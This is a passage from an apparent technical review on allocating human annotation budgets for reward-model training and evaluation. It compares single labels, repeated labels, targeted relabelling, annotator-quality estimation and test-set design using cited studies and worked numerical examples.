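| 70% | 8.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 90% | 7.2 points | 1.9 points |

With six extra labels for these three comparisons, the rule assigns two to the 70% comparison, then two to the 90% comparison, then two more to the 70% comparison. The hardest comparison gets none, because two more labels that are nearly guesses would add little. A team that spends its extra labels on the comparisons that look most ambiguous can therefore waste them.

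Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, so the team has to estimate the value of another label from the labels it already has, or from a model trained on them.

### Relabelling what looks wrong

A trained model can help identify labels that are probably mistakes. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used this to compare three ways of using 12,000 labels: labelling 12,000 examples once, labelling 4,000 examples three times, or labelling 10,000 examples once and adding two more labels to each of the 1,000 most suspicious. In the third plan, they trained a model on the single labels and stopped when its performance on separate data no longer improved, before it could memorise mistakes. They then ranked the examples by training loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. After relabelling the top 1,000, they continued training on the corrected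 data.

The four tasks were spotting offensive language, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), judging sentiment, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. Each score is an average over three models of different sizes (two for question answering), with three runs per model.

| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | 10,000 once, suspects relabelled | Standard deviation between runs |
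|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | About 0.5 |
| Language inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | About 0.5 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | About 1.5 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | About 4.5 |

Labelling every comparison three times did worse than labelling each one once, for every combination of model and task. The evidence for targeted relabelling is much weaker, since its gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points are smaller than the variation between runs. A method that learns the typical pattern of errors during training and needs no second labels did slightly better on the two tasks where results varied least between runs.

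Careful selection mattered, though. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 random examples instead, the medium-sized model did worse on all four tasks than with 12,000 single labels. On sentiment, the scores were 55.8 with random relabelling, 57.2 with single labels and 57.4 with targeted relabelling. About 57% of the sentiment labels that the targeted method picked were wrong.

These comparisons leave out the cost of preparing new examples. The plan with relabelling needs 2,000 fewer examples. If preparing an example costs as much as one label, that plan costs the same as 22,000 labels, compared with 24,000 for the single-label plan, so relabelling is preferable when the two plans are equally accurate.

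For preference data, relabelling only the suspicious labels carries a risk that doesn't show up in these tasks. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. A reward model trained on their labels predicts that long answers win, so it flags the 30% of labels that favour short answers as suspicious. If the team buys two more labels for each flagged comparison and takes a majority vote, the short answer still wins only if at least one of the two new annotators prefers it, which happens 51% of the time. Short answers therefore win 15% of the comparisons instead of 30%. This is a larger distortion than collecting three labels on every comparison would cause, since short answers would then win 22%.

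Keeping every label as a separate training example avoids the problem. In 100 comparisons, 30 of the first labels favour the short answer. Of the 60 new labels, 18 also favour it, which makes 48 out of 160, or 30% again. With equally weighted soft labels, the average for short answers would be only 16%.

### Many labels on a few examples

Extra labels can also teach a model how much people disagree. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared two ways to spend 150,000 labels on language inference. One model trained on 150,000 examples with a single label each. The other trained on 145,000 examples with a single label each, then on 500 examples with ten labels each, which took 3% of the budget. For those 500, the training target was the share of annotators who chose each answer.

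The researchers tested both models on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and actual shares, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.572 to 0.216. Accuracy against the majority of the 100 annotators rose from 57.8% to 64.6%. The order of training mattered. When the researchers shuffled the 500 examples in with the rest, the divergence fell only to 0.370 and accuracy rose only to 58.4%.

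Part of this gain probably came from training last on examples that resemble the test, which should help even with one label on each. The 500 examples came from the same collection as the test examples, while the single labels came from the much larger original training set. Measured against the older majority labels from five annotators, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

A test with a much smaller budget compared 1,000 examples labelled once with 500 labelled twice. Accuracy was slightly higher with two labels per example (61.4%) than with one (60.2%). Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this holds in general, since models also benefit from varied examples.

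Some of the benefit is available more cheaply. A model trained on single labels tends to be overconfident, and dividing its outputs by a suitable constant before converting them to probabilities reduces this. In an experiment with a larger training set, this correction reduced the divergence from 0.799 to 0.324, about three quarters of the way to the 0.180 achieved with ten-label examples. A small set with repeated labels is enough to fit the constant. However, the correction doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, and it makes the model less confident even about sentence pairs on which everyone agrees.

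For preference data, this suggests collecting several labels on a few hundred comparisons from the prompts that matter most, and using them to correct the reward model's confidence. The choice of comparisons may not matter much for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that the easiest examples helped least, but the differences were small. They also got similar results with five, ten or twenty labels per example.

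### New comparison or second label?

Both studies fixed the split between new examples and repeated labels beforehand. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) instead adjusts it based on the labels collected so far. The method scores every item by estimating how likely its current best answer is to be right, and the items with the lowest scores get the next labels. Unlabeled items are scored on the same scale, so the method can compare labeling a new item with relabeling an old one.

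The score is a weighted average of three kinds of prediction: the model's probability for the current best answer, a probability based on each annotator's vote, and a pure guess. The guess has the same weight as an average annotator, so it keeps the score low for items with few labels and counts for less as labels accumulate.

Suppose the model gives one of two responses a 70% chance of being better, a typical annotator picks the consensus answer 80% of the time, and all weights are equal. The scores are then:

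| Labels on the comparison so far | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One, against the model's prediction | (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.53 |
| Two, one for each response | (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 4 | 0.55 |
| None | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.60 |
| One, in line with the model's prediction | (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.67 |

The method would first check the label that contradicts the model, then settle the tie, then label the new comparison. The comparison on which the model and the annotator agree would come last.

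In one experiment, Goh and Mueller simulated annotators with different error rates and trained a classifier to choose a robot's direction from its sensor readings. Allowing relabels was never worse than labelling only new examples, and the advantage grew with the error rate. They conclude that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. OpenAI's preference annotators had an estimated error rate of about 16%, a little below that level.

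The threshold is only a rough guide. The unlabelled pool held 1,500 items, so a team that bought labels only for new items soon had few useful ones left. The two plans also used different rules for choosing new items, so relabelling may not account for all of the gain. The method would also be harder to apply to a reward model, because after each batch every item needs new predictions from models that were not trained on it.

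The score also works poorly when annotators disagree. If ten annotators split five to five on the comparison above, its score falls to 0.52, lower than after one vote for each response. The method would keep requesting labels for a comparison that has no majority preference. A team could prevent this by capping the number of labels per comparison, or by treating a stable even split as the answer.

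### Stopping before the last vote

A team that wants majority votes can save labels by stopping early. If it plans five votes, it can stop as soon as three annotators agree, because the remaining votes can't change the result. When each annotator picks the same response with probability 0.7, this takes 3.9 votes on average, and with probability 0.9 it takes 3.3.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) goes further and cancels individual votes that will probably end up in the minority. An item qualifies once it has at least three votes and no more than 20% of them dissent, so the first three or four votes have to be unanimous. A statistical model then estimates the chance that the next annotator will disagree with the eventual majority, based on how ambiguous the image is, how often that annotator has disagreed before and what kind of question it is. If the chance is high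 enough, the platform cancels the assignment.

Cancelling votes can help by lowering the error rate among those that remain. Suppose 20% of votes are wrong, and the statistical model cancels 60% of the wrong votes and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 votes, it cancels 12 wrong and 8 correct ones. Of the remaining 80, 8 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10%.

The researchers replayed about a million recorded answers to yes-or-no questions about people in street photographs. After a 36-hour learning period, and with hourly updates to the statistical model, their policy cancelled 35% of the votes and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. Cancelling the same number of votes at random preserved fewer of those labels. The policy's cuts were uneven across annotators, and 9 of the 87 lost more than half of their work.

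Such savings would be much smaller for preference data. In the photograph study, only 4.2% of the votes disagreed with the majority, and every question had between five and twelve votes. Most preference datasets have one to five labels per comparison, so a rule that starts cancelling labels after three unanimous votes would rarely cancel any.

Under the policy, a dataset also counts as good if it has the same majority labels. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, a dissenting answer can still contain useful information. Cancelling votes because they would probably dissent makes annotators seem to agree more than they do, which defeats the purpose of soft labels. Stopping after three matching votes is safer in this respect because it depends only on past votes, so if every label counts as a separate training example, the overall share for each side stays correct on average.

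### The measured value of a second label

Wen and colleagues measured how much each further label adds, using three collections of dialogues in which three people had labelled the emotion of every utterance. They hid one annotator's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The table shows how much each revealed label improved the prediction, in nats. An improvement of x nats multiplies the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the hidden labels by e^x.

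| Dataset | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

On IEMOCAP, the first label raised the typical probability of the hidden label by 79% and the second raised it by another 25%. In all three datasets, the gain from the second label was 32% to 38% of the gain from the first, so the gains diminish, as the greedy rule requires.

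The sizes of the gains in the table don't carry over to preference data. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on half of the comparisons and 80% prefer B on the other half. By the same calculation, the first label improves the prediction of another person's choice by 0.066 nats, the second by 0.034 and the third by 0.025. All three gains are small because there are only two options and people often disagree. Each label still adds less than the one before, but the second adds about half as much as the first, a larger fraction than for emotions.

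Wen and colleagues also compared spreading labels evenly with concentrating them, for average budgets of 0.5 to 2.5 labels per utterance. The concentrated plan put three labels on some utterances and none on the rest. With an average of one label, for example, the even plan labels every utterance once, while the concentrated plan labels a third of them three times. The even spread did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant.

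However, the test scored predictions of how three people would label the next utterance in the dialogue, including cases where the current utterance had no label. This heavily penalises leaving utterances unlabelled. A team collecting preferences would never prepare the comparisons it didn't plan to label, and its reward model has to work on entirely new prompts. On IEMOCAP, once the forecaster had one label, the value of another label for predicting the next utterance was almost unrelated to its value for the current one.

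An uneven plan can still beat the even spread when the value of a label is predictable. The researchers trained a simple regression to estimate each utterance's gains before anyone labelled it, then applied the greedy rule. This did better than the even spread at all five budgets on IEMOCAP and M3ED, but at none on EmoWOZ, where the available features were poor predictors of which utterances needed more labels. On M3ED, giving more labels to utterances whose two most likely emotions were close did worse than the even spread. Before building an adaptive system, a team could run the same test against an even spread on a small, fully labelled sample of comparisons.

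The study is a preprint on emotion labels. It did not train a reward model or include a cost for preparation. It supports spreading labels across many items when every item needs a prediction, and it gives a method for measuring the value of a second label. It is still unknown whether a second label improves a model of preferences.

### Choosing pairs for people and for models

For a reward model, the value of a label depends on what the other comparisons have already taught it. The Fisher information from the linear Bradley-Terry model can measure this. Let I be the information so far, d the difference in features between the two responses, and p the chance that an annotator prefers the first. Define

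h = p(1 − p) × dᵀ I⁻¹ d

This is large when the result is uncertain and the pair differs in a way that few earlier comparisons covered. One common measure of the total information is the logarithm of the determinant of I, which grows as the uncertainty about all the weights together shrinks. The k-th new label on the pair raises it by

log[(1 + k × h) / (1 + (k − 1) × h)]

For the unusual pair (h = 1), the first label adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. For the familiar pair (h = 0.4), the first label adds 0.34. A second label on the unusual pair is worth more than a first label on the familiar one, even if both pairs are ready to label. The greedy rule is a sensible guide here because the gains always diminish. However, labels on different pairs also affect one another's value, so the rule no longer guarantees the best result.

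Selecting pairs by a small predicted score gap favours a large p(1 − p) but ignores the rest of the formula. The full formula can also be unreliable, because an early reward model may be wrong about both p and the relevant features. Mixing in some randomly chosen comparisons protects against this.

A knockout tournament chooses pairs without a reward model. With eight responses to one prompt, seven comparisons produce a winner. If annotators pick the better response 70% of the time in every round, the best response wins all three of its matches only 34% of the time. Two extra labels in the final raise this to 38%. Adding two extra labels to every first-round match has the same effect but takes eight extra labels instead of two. So a team that wants a reliable winner should save its repeated labels for the final. If the final is close, the extra labels help less, but choosing the wrong finalist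 also does less harm.

A language model can also provide cheap first labels, so that people label only the difficult comparisons. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on the 70% of comparisons where its confidence is high and 55% of the time on the rest, while people are right 75% of the time on both. The model alone would label 76% of comparisons correctly, and people alone 75%. Using human labels for the 30% where the model's confidence is low, and the model's labels for the rest, would raise this to 82%.

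The right share depends on where the model's mistakes are. The model's confidence is a poor guide if it is confidently wrong about a whole class of prompts, for example because it prefers long answers. To find such classes, a team needs some comparisons with both human and model labels, like those in MultiPref. Miranda's *Hybrid preferences* uses MultiPref to train a predictor of how good a reward model each mix of the two would produce, and picks the mix with the best prediction.

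### Checking annotators with overlap

Repeated labels can be worth buying even when they hardly improve the labels themselves, because they show which annotators to keep. ActiveLab, for example, weights each annotator by

weight = 1 − (1 − agreement with others) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. With two responses in random order, the baseline is about 50%. An annotator who agrees with others 75% of the time gets a weight of 0.5, and one who agrees 50% of the time gets zero. The calculation uses only items with several labels.

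A small overlap gives only a rough estimate of each annotator's agreement rate. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 comparisons each. If colleagues had repeated only 10% of them, each annotator's rate would have rested on about 22 comparisons, with a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. That is just enough to distinguish someone who guesses from someone with a typical agreement rate of 73%. For annotators who label thousands of comparisons, a much smaller percentage needs to be repeated.

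Gold questions, comparisons whose answers the team already knows, make each check more informative. Suppose a careful annotator gets 90% of them right and a careless one 70%. If passing requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20, 96% of careful annotators will pass, and so will 24% of careless ones. But the answers have to be beyond dispute, so gold questions are often easier than ordinary comparisons, and an annotator can pass them all and still guess on close ones.

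Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates accuracy without known answers. It alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the annotators. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all label the same 50 comparisons. They are unanimous on 22. Carla disagrees with the other two on 15, Ben on 7 and Ana on 6. In its simplest form, with one accuracy for each annotator, the method works like this:

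1. Take the majority vote as the right answer and count how often each annotator gave it. Ana gets 44 out of 50 (88%), Ben 43 (86%) and Carla 35 (70%).
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each majority is to be right. An annotator with accuracy q who voted with the majority multiplies its odds by q / (1 − q), and one who voted against it divides them by the same amount. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Carla, the odds are (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30) / (0.88/0.12) = 1.95, or a probability of 66%.
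3. Calculate the accuracies again. On those six comparisons, Ana now gets credit for 34% of a right answer each time, and Ben and Carla for 66%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Chance that Ben and Carla are right against Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From majority votes | 88% | 86% | 70% | 66% |
| After one update | 86% | 84% | 63% | 58% |
| At the end | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

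The final estimates reverse six of the majority votes, because Ana alone is more reliable than Ben and Carla together. A shortcut confirms the result. Ana agrees with Ben on 74% of the comparisons and with Carla on 58%, while Ben and Carla agree on 56%. If their mistakes are independent,

(2 × Ana's accuracy − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.58 − 1) / (2 × 0.56 − 1) = 0.64

which gives an accuracy of 90%. The shortcut also shows how fragile the estimate is. With 50 comparisons, the 56% has a standard error of 7 points, so Ben and Carla might really agree no more often than two people who guess. A team needs far more overlap before it overrules majorities on this basis.

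The full method estimates each annotator's accuracy separately for each possible right answer. If the answers are "first response" and "second response", this reveals annotators who favour whichever response they read first. The method still assumes that each comparison has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carla both choose long answers out of habit, their agreement makes them look accurate and makes Ana look careless. Like RE-PO's annotator weights, the accuracy estimates can also be too low for careful annotators with unusual taste.

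Asking an annotator the same question again avoids the comparison with other people's taste. Suppose an annotator pays attention a share η of the time and otherwise guesses, and two attentive judgements of the same comparison agree a share a of the time. Then

agreement with an attentive expert = ½ + η × (a − ½)

agreement with oneself = ½ + η² × (a − ½)

With a = 0.9, an annotator who pays attention 90% of the time agrees with the expert on 86% of comparisons and with their own earlier answers on 82%. For one who pays attention 60% of the time, the rates are 74% and 64%. Checking annotators against their own earlier answers separates the two by 18 points, compared with 12 for the expert check, because the annotator can be careless on either of the two answers being compared. This self-check also needs no expert, but enough time must pass between the questions for the annotator to forget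 the first answer.

But a self-check can't detect a consistent bad habit. An annotator who always picks the longer response agrees with themselves every time, though an expert would soon notice. A project can cover both problems by using a few expert answers to look for bad habits and some repeated questions to look for inattention. A repeated question should keep its original format, because Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often changed their preferences when the format changed.

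Ordinary chatbot users rarely answer the same question twice, and nobody else judges their private prompts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates the quality of their labels without a second person by having two different models, or two versions of one model, write the responses. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time and a user does so only 55% of the time, that user was probably attentive in about a quarter of the comparisons. With 40 labels, the standard error of the user's 55% is 8 points, so a reliable estimate needs many more labels from that user. The estimate also depends on attentive users sharing a general preference for the stronger model, so an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

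## How many labels does each test comparison need?

A training set has to teach a model how people judge comparisons it has never seen. A test set only has to rank trained models correctly and sometimes measure how good each one is. During training, a model can make up for a wrong label by learning from similar comparisons. A test has no such correction, so if an annotator picks the worse response, a reward model that chose the better one loses the point.

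A wrong label can count against either of two competing models, so over many comparisons these errors largely cancel out. Repeated labels are worth buying only if they reduce the remaining error by more than extra comparisons would. Many teams buy cleaner labels for testing than for training, including the vaccine-messaging project, which collected one label per training response and three per test response.

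### The case for one label

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved that collecting one label per example is the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers if the budget is large enough and new examples cost nothing to prepare. A reward model counts as a binary classifier here because in each comparison it gives the higher score to either the right response or the wrong one.

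Take two reward models that are right on 80% and 70% of comparisons, and annotators who are right 70% of the time. A comparison helps the better model if only that model matches the test label, and helps the worse model in the opposite case. If both models choose the same response, it changes nothing. Let p be the accuracy of the worse model, ε the better model's advantage and q the accuracy of the test label. If all errors are independent,

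P(point for the better model) = qε + p(1 − p − ε)

P(point for the worse model) = (1 − q)ε + p(1 − p − ε)

With single labels, these chances are 21% and 17%, so the better model gains an average lead of 4 points per 100 comparisons. A majority vote of three raises q to 0.784 and the lead to 5.7 points per 100. But the same money then buys only a third as many comparisons. With 300 labels, the designs compare as follows (the last column uses a normal approximation):

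| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Average lead, in points | Typical random error, in points | Chance that the better model comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 86% |
| 3 | 100 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 80% |
| 5 | 60 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 77% |

The signal measure for training data favours single labels for the same reason. A vote of three labels costs three times as much as one label but never gives three times the signal.

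That reasoning compares only averages and typical errors. For the proof, Dorner and Hardt needed to know exactly how fast the chance of a wrong ranking shrinks as the budget grows. They used Cramér's theorem, a result about rare outcomes of sums of many random terms. In the example, making a wrong ranking ten times less likely takes about 1,090 more single labels, or about 1,610 more labels with votes of three.

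The theorem covers only large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it also holds for small ones, and they found no convincing exception in nearly five billion combinations of settings. They also extend it to models whose errors are related to each other and to the annotators' errors. The main condition is that the labels must be at least as accurate where only the better model is right as where only the worse one is. In addition, differences in difficulty between comparisons must not systematically favour the vote.

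Reward models can violate the main condition. Suppose that annotators and the worse of two reward models both tend to prefer longer answers, even when they are worse. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the models differ on 200, and the better model is right on 120 of these. Annotators are right only 60% of the time on those 120, where the longer answer is worse, and 90% of the time on the other 80. With one label per comparison, the worse model matches 120 labels on average and the better model matches 80. Labeling more comparisons once each only makes this result more certain. Majority votes would reverse it, but only with more than 20 labels per comparison. If most annotators preferred the longer answers on those 120 comparisons, majority votes would make the problem worse.

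The theorem defines the right answer as the majority's choice, so it does not cover ranking by average utility. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for examples that are expensive to prepare, where the formula for the best K can favour several labels per example, and for teams that need a model's exact accuracy more than its rank. Even for an ordinary ranking, they suggest first collecting several labels on a small sample to check whether the instructions are clear and the annotators suitable.

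### Repeating a whole study

Translation ratings are a practical test of the same choice. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems on 181 documents. The same three annotators checked every system's translation of a given document. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

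The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then measured how often a repeated study would match the first on the direction of every significant difference between systems. For the same number of ratings, studies of n documents with one rating each were consistently more stable than studies of n/2 documents with two ratings each.

A lot of the noise evidently came from differences between documents, which a second rating can't average out. Two annotators' rankings of the Chinese systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they both rated.

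Stability was also roughly twice as high for German when the same annotator rated all the systems' translations of a document as when the researchers assigned translations freely. A strict annotator who rates every system affects them all equally. Preference comparisons already have this advantage, since one person judges both responses.

Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings to draw on and used expert annotators, so their result may not apply to crowd workers. A ranking can also be stable but wrong if every study repeats the same bias.

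### The case for many labels

Homan, Korn and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024; published in a conference volume in 2026). They simulated tests based on seven datasets, most of which contain ratings of offensive or abusive text. In each simulation, model A's ratings come from the same distribution as people's, while model B's are shifted up or down by a random amount on each item, so model A is better by design. They looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could show that model A was better at the 5% level.

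They scored each model mainly by mean absolute error, the average distance between its mean rating of an item and people's mean rating. With shifts of up to 0.1, 100 ratings per item worked best on six of the seven datasets. For toxic comments, the smallest sufficient budget was 2,000 ratings, enough for only 20 comments at 100 ratings each. On the seventh dataset, ten ratings per item worked best, but one was enough with shifts of up to 0.2.

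Homan and colleagues write that another metric, the share of items on which A is closer to people than B, benefits more from adding items than from adding ratings per item. Their results only partly support this, because 100 ratings per item were also best for that metric on six datasets at the 0.1 level.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, extended the simulator to answers that fall into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". It works as follows:

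1. For each item, draw the share of people who would give each answer, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw K human answers and K answers from model A using these shares.
3. Blend the shares with random noise, and draw K answers from model B using the result.
4. Score both models against the human answers.
5. Repeat the process 1,000 times, and compare the results with those of two equally good models.

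The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item (K). Their data covered toxic comments, the safety of 350 chatbot conversations (the DICES dataset), offensive text judged by people from 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets. Accuracy measures how often a model's most frequent answer matches people's most frequent answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and people's shares for each answer. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result with 30% noise, and the best K at that budget.

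| Dataset | Budget for accuracy | Best K | Budget for total variation | Best K | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that, across all their metrics, a budget of 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough, usually with more than 10 labels per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority, and more annotators per item for checking whether it reflects the range of opinion.

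The last column of the table calls for caution, because six conversations are too few to rank real chatbots reliably, however many people judge each one. Six are enough in the simulator because it adds the same proportion of noise to every item, which makes model B a little worse on almost all of them. Real models have different strengths, and the better one may still lose on 40% of prompts. A small test can easily include too many of those prompts, and collecting more labels on each doesn't correct for that.

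The simulated models also answer every item K times, so part of the benefit of a larger K comes from averaging out the models' own randomness, which requires no human labels. A reward model normally gives the same score every time, so it would not gain from this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their results on newly collected data or tried other kinds of noise.

Even in the simulator, a large K can bring surprisingly little. For toxic comments with 2,500 labels and 20% noise, the better model came out ahead in this share of simulations:

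| Labels per comment | Comments | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy falls below 50% partly because ties are common with so few comments. Measured by total variation, 250 labels per comment did one percentage point better than one label. The usual three to five labels may be a poor compromise.

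### Measuring the whole range of answers

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model favours the response most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that gives A a 70% chance of being preferred and one that gives it a 100% chance are both counted as correct. A test of how well models reflect disagreement should score the first model higher, but whether it does can depend on the metric and the number of labels per comparison.

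With two responses, total variation is twice the absolute difference between the predicted share and the share in the labels. A single label is either 0 or 1. The average absolute error of the 70% model is therefore

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

while that of the 100% model is only 0.30. With single labels, this metric favours the overconfident model, and adding more comparisons doesn't change that. With two labels per comparison, the models are almost level, and with five, the 70% model is clearly ahead (0.17 against 0.30).

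Squared error avoids the problem. If a share p of people prefer A and a model predicts f, the average squared error against the share in K labels is

p(1 − p)/K + (f − p)²

Label noise adds the same amount to both models' squared errors on average. With K = 1, the 70% model has an average error of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30, so single labels rank them correctly on average. A team can therefore use single labels to test whether a reward model's probabilities are accurate overall. *Forest vs Tree* did not test squared error, so its advice to collect many labels may not apply here.

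### Sampling people as well as comparisons

The two simulators treat every answer as if it came from a new person. In real datasets, one annotator usually judges many items, and someone who is strict about one is often strict about the next. Pandita, Korn and colleagues tested the effect of including this pattern in a simulation in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They resampled answers from real datasets that record who gave each one, instead of using fitted distributions.

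All 123 annotators in DICES judged all 350 conversations. The researchers compared drawing new annotators for each conversation with using the same K annotators throughout. For mean absolute error with 30% noise, using the same annotators raised the best K from 40 to 100, the largest value they tried, but the budget needed for significance stayed at 1,000 labels. With 20% noise, that budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500. The increase was larger for accuracy, which at 20% noise needed 25,000 labels with new annotators and did not reach significance even at 50,000 with the same ones.

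In the toxicity data, the same annotators judged all 20 comments in a batch. At 30% noise, the required budgets were two to five times as large when the simulation preserved these batches. For accuracy, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500 labels, but K = 1 remained best. For mean absolute error, it doubled to 1,000 labels, and the best K rose from 9 to 20. Each comment had only about five annotators, so the simulation reached K = 20 by counting some of them several times.

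The DICES result does not mean that every comparison needs 100 labels. When the same group judges everything, K is also the total number of people in the study, so the only way to include more people is to increase K. A test set with one label per comparison can include just as many people by giving each person different comparisons.

The earlier variance formula for how often people prefer model A's responses to model B's needs an extra term to show this. If R people each supply an equal share of the labels, the variance is roughly

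V_comparisons / N + V_annotators / R + V_rest / (number of labels)

V_annotators measures how much people differ in their overall preference for A. Let the three variances be 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13. The second figure means that one person's preference rate typically differs from the average by 14 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, the results are:

| Design | K | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people judge the same 10 comparisons | 100 | 10.2 points |
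| 5 people judge the same 200 comparisons | 5 | 6.8 points |
| 5 people judge 200 different comparisons each | 1 | 6.5 points |
| 50 people judge 20 different comparisons each | 1 | 2.5 points |

When the same five people provide all the labels, one label per comparison is hardly better than five, because their personal tastes account for most of the error. Spreading single labels over 50 people reduces that error much more, so a team should limit how many test labels any one person provides. At one stage, by contrast, about 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's labels. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although only their German data supported this. In their Chinese data, uneven workloads gave more stable rankings.

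### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Single labels can rank reward models correctly and still make all of them look worse than they are. Suppose a new annotator agrees with the majority of people on 75% of comparisons. A perfect reward model, which always picks the response the majority prefers, will then match only 75% of single labels. If label errors are unrelated to the model's errors,

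measured accuracy = 0.25 + 0.5 × true accuracy

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |

A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore score 70%. A team can use the formula to correct the score by subtracting 25 percentage points and doubling the result. This also doubles the random error, and the correction is only as accurate as the 75% estimate.

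Majority votes raise the ceiling. If a new annotator agrees with the majority 75% of the time on every comparison, the highest score is 84% with three labels, 90% with five and 95% with nine. In practice, some comparisons are much closer than others. If the agreement rate is 95% on half of the comparisons and 55% on the rest, a vote of three raises the ceiling only to 78%. If people agree completely on half of the comparisons and split evenly on the others, the ceiling stays at 75% however many labels are collected.

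A team can put limits on the ceiling by collecting a second label on a random part of the test set. If two annotators agree a share a of the time, the ceiling for single labels lies between

a and ½ + ½ × √(2a − 1)

The best possible score is at the lower limit if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, and at the upper limit if all comparisons are equally difficult. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the limits at 72.6% and 83.6%. Its reward models scored 72.4% on labels from annotators in their training groups, so they may have been much closer to the best possible score than they appear.

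A model that scores above the ceiling may have seen the test data during training, or learned the habits of the particular people who labelled it.

### More responses to each prompt

Another way to add depth to a test set is to compare more responses to the same prompt, with one label per comparison. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this makes a better benchmark. They judged a benchmark by whether its scores for reward models predict how good a language model becomes when it optimises for each one.

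The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They measured each substitute's accuracy, used the substitute to improve a language model, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the language model achieved. They did this with both best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

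With five responses per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation between accuracy and the final result rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the reported variation in the two-response figures. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

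Those comparisons leave out the labelling cost, which matters because five responses form ten pairs. Wen and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of pairwise labels and had simulated annotators sort the responses, making mistakes according to a Bradley-Terry model. Seven comparisons are enough to sort five responses and so order all ten pairs, but one wrong label can put several pairs in the wrong order.

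At a fixed labelling budget, more responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, although the benefit quickly levelled off when the budget was small. With PPO, they gave no significant advantage. The simulated annotators shared one measure of quality, so the experiment does not cover differences in taste. A few extra responses per prompt are therefore a reasonable choice for a benchmark of best-of-n sampling, but there is little evidence for preferring them to new prompts when the reward model will guide reinforcement learning.
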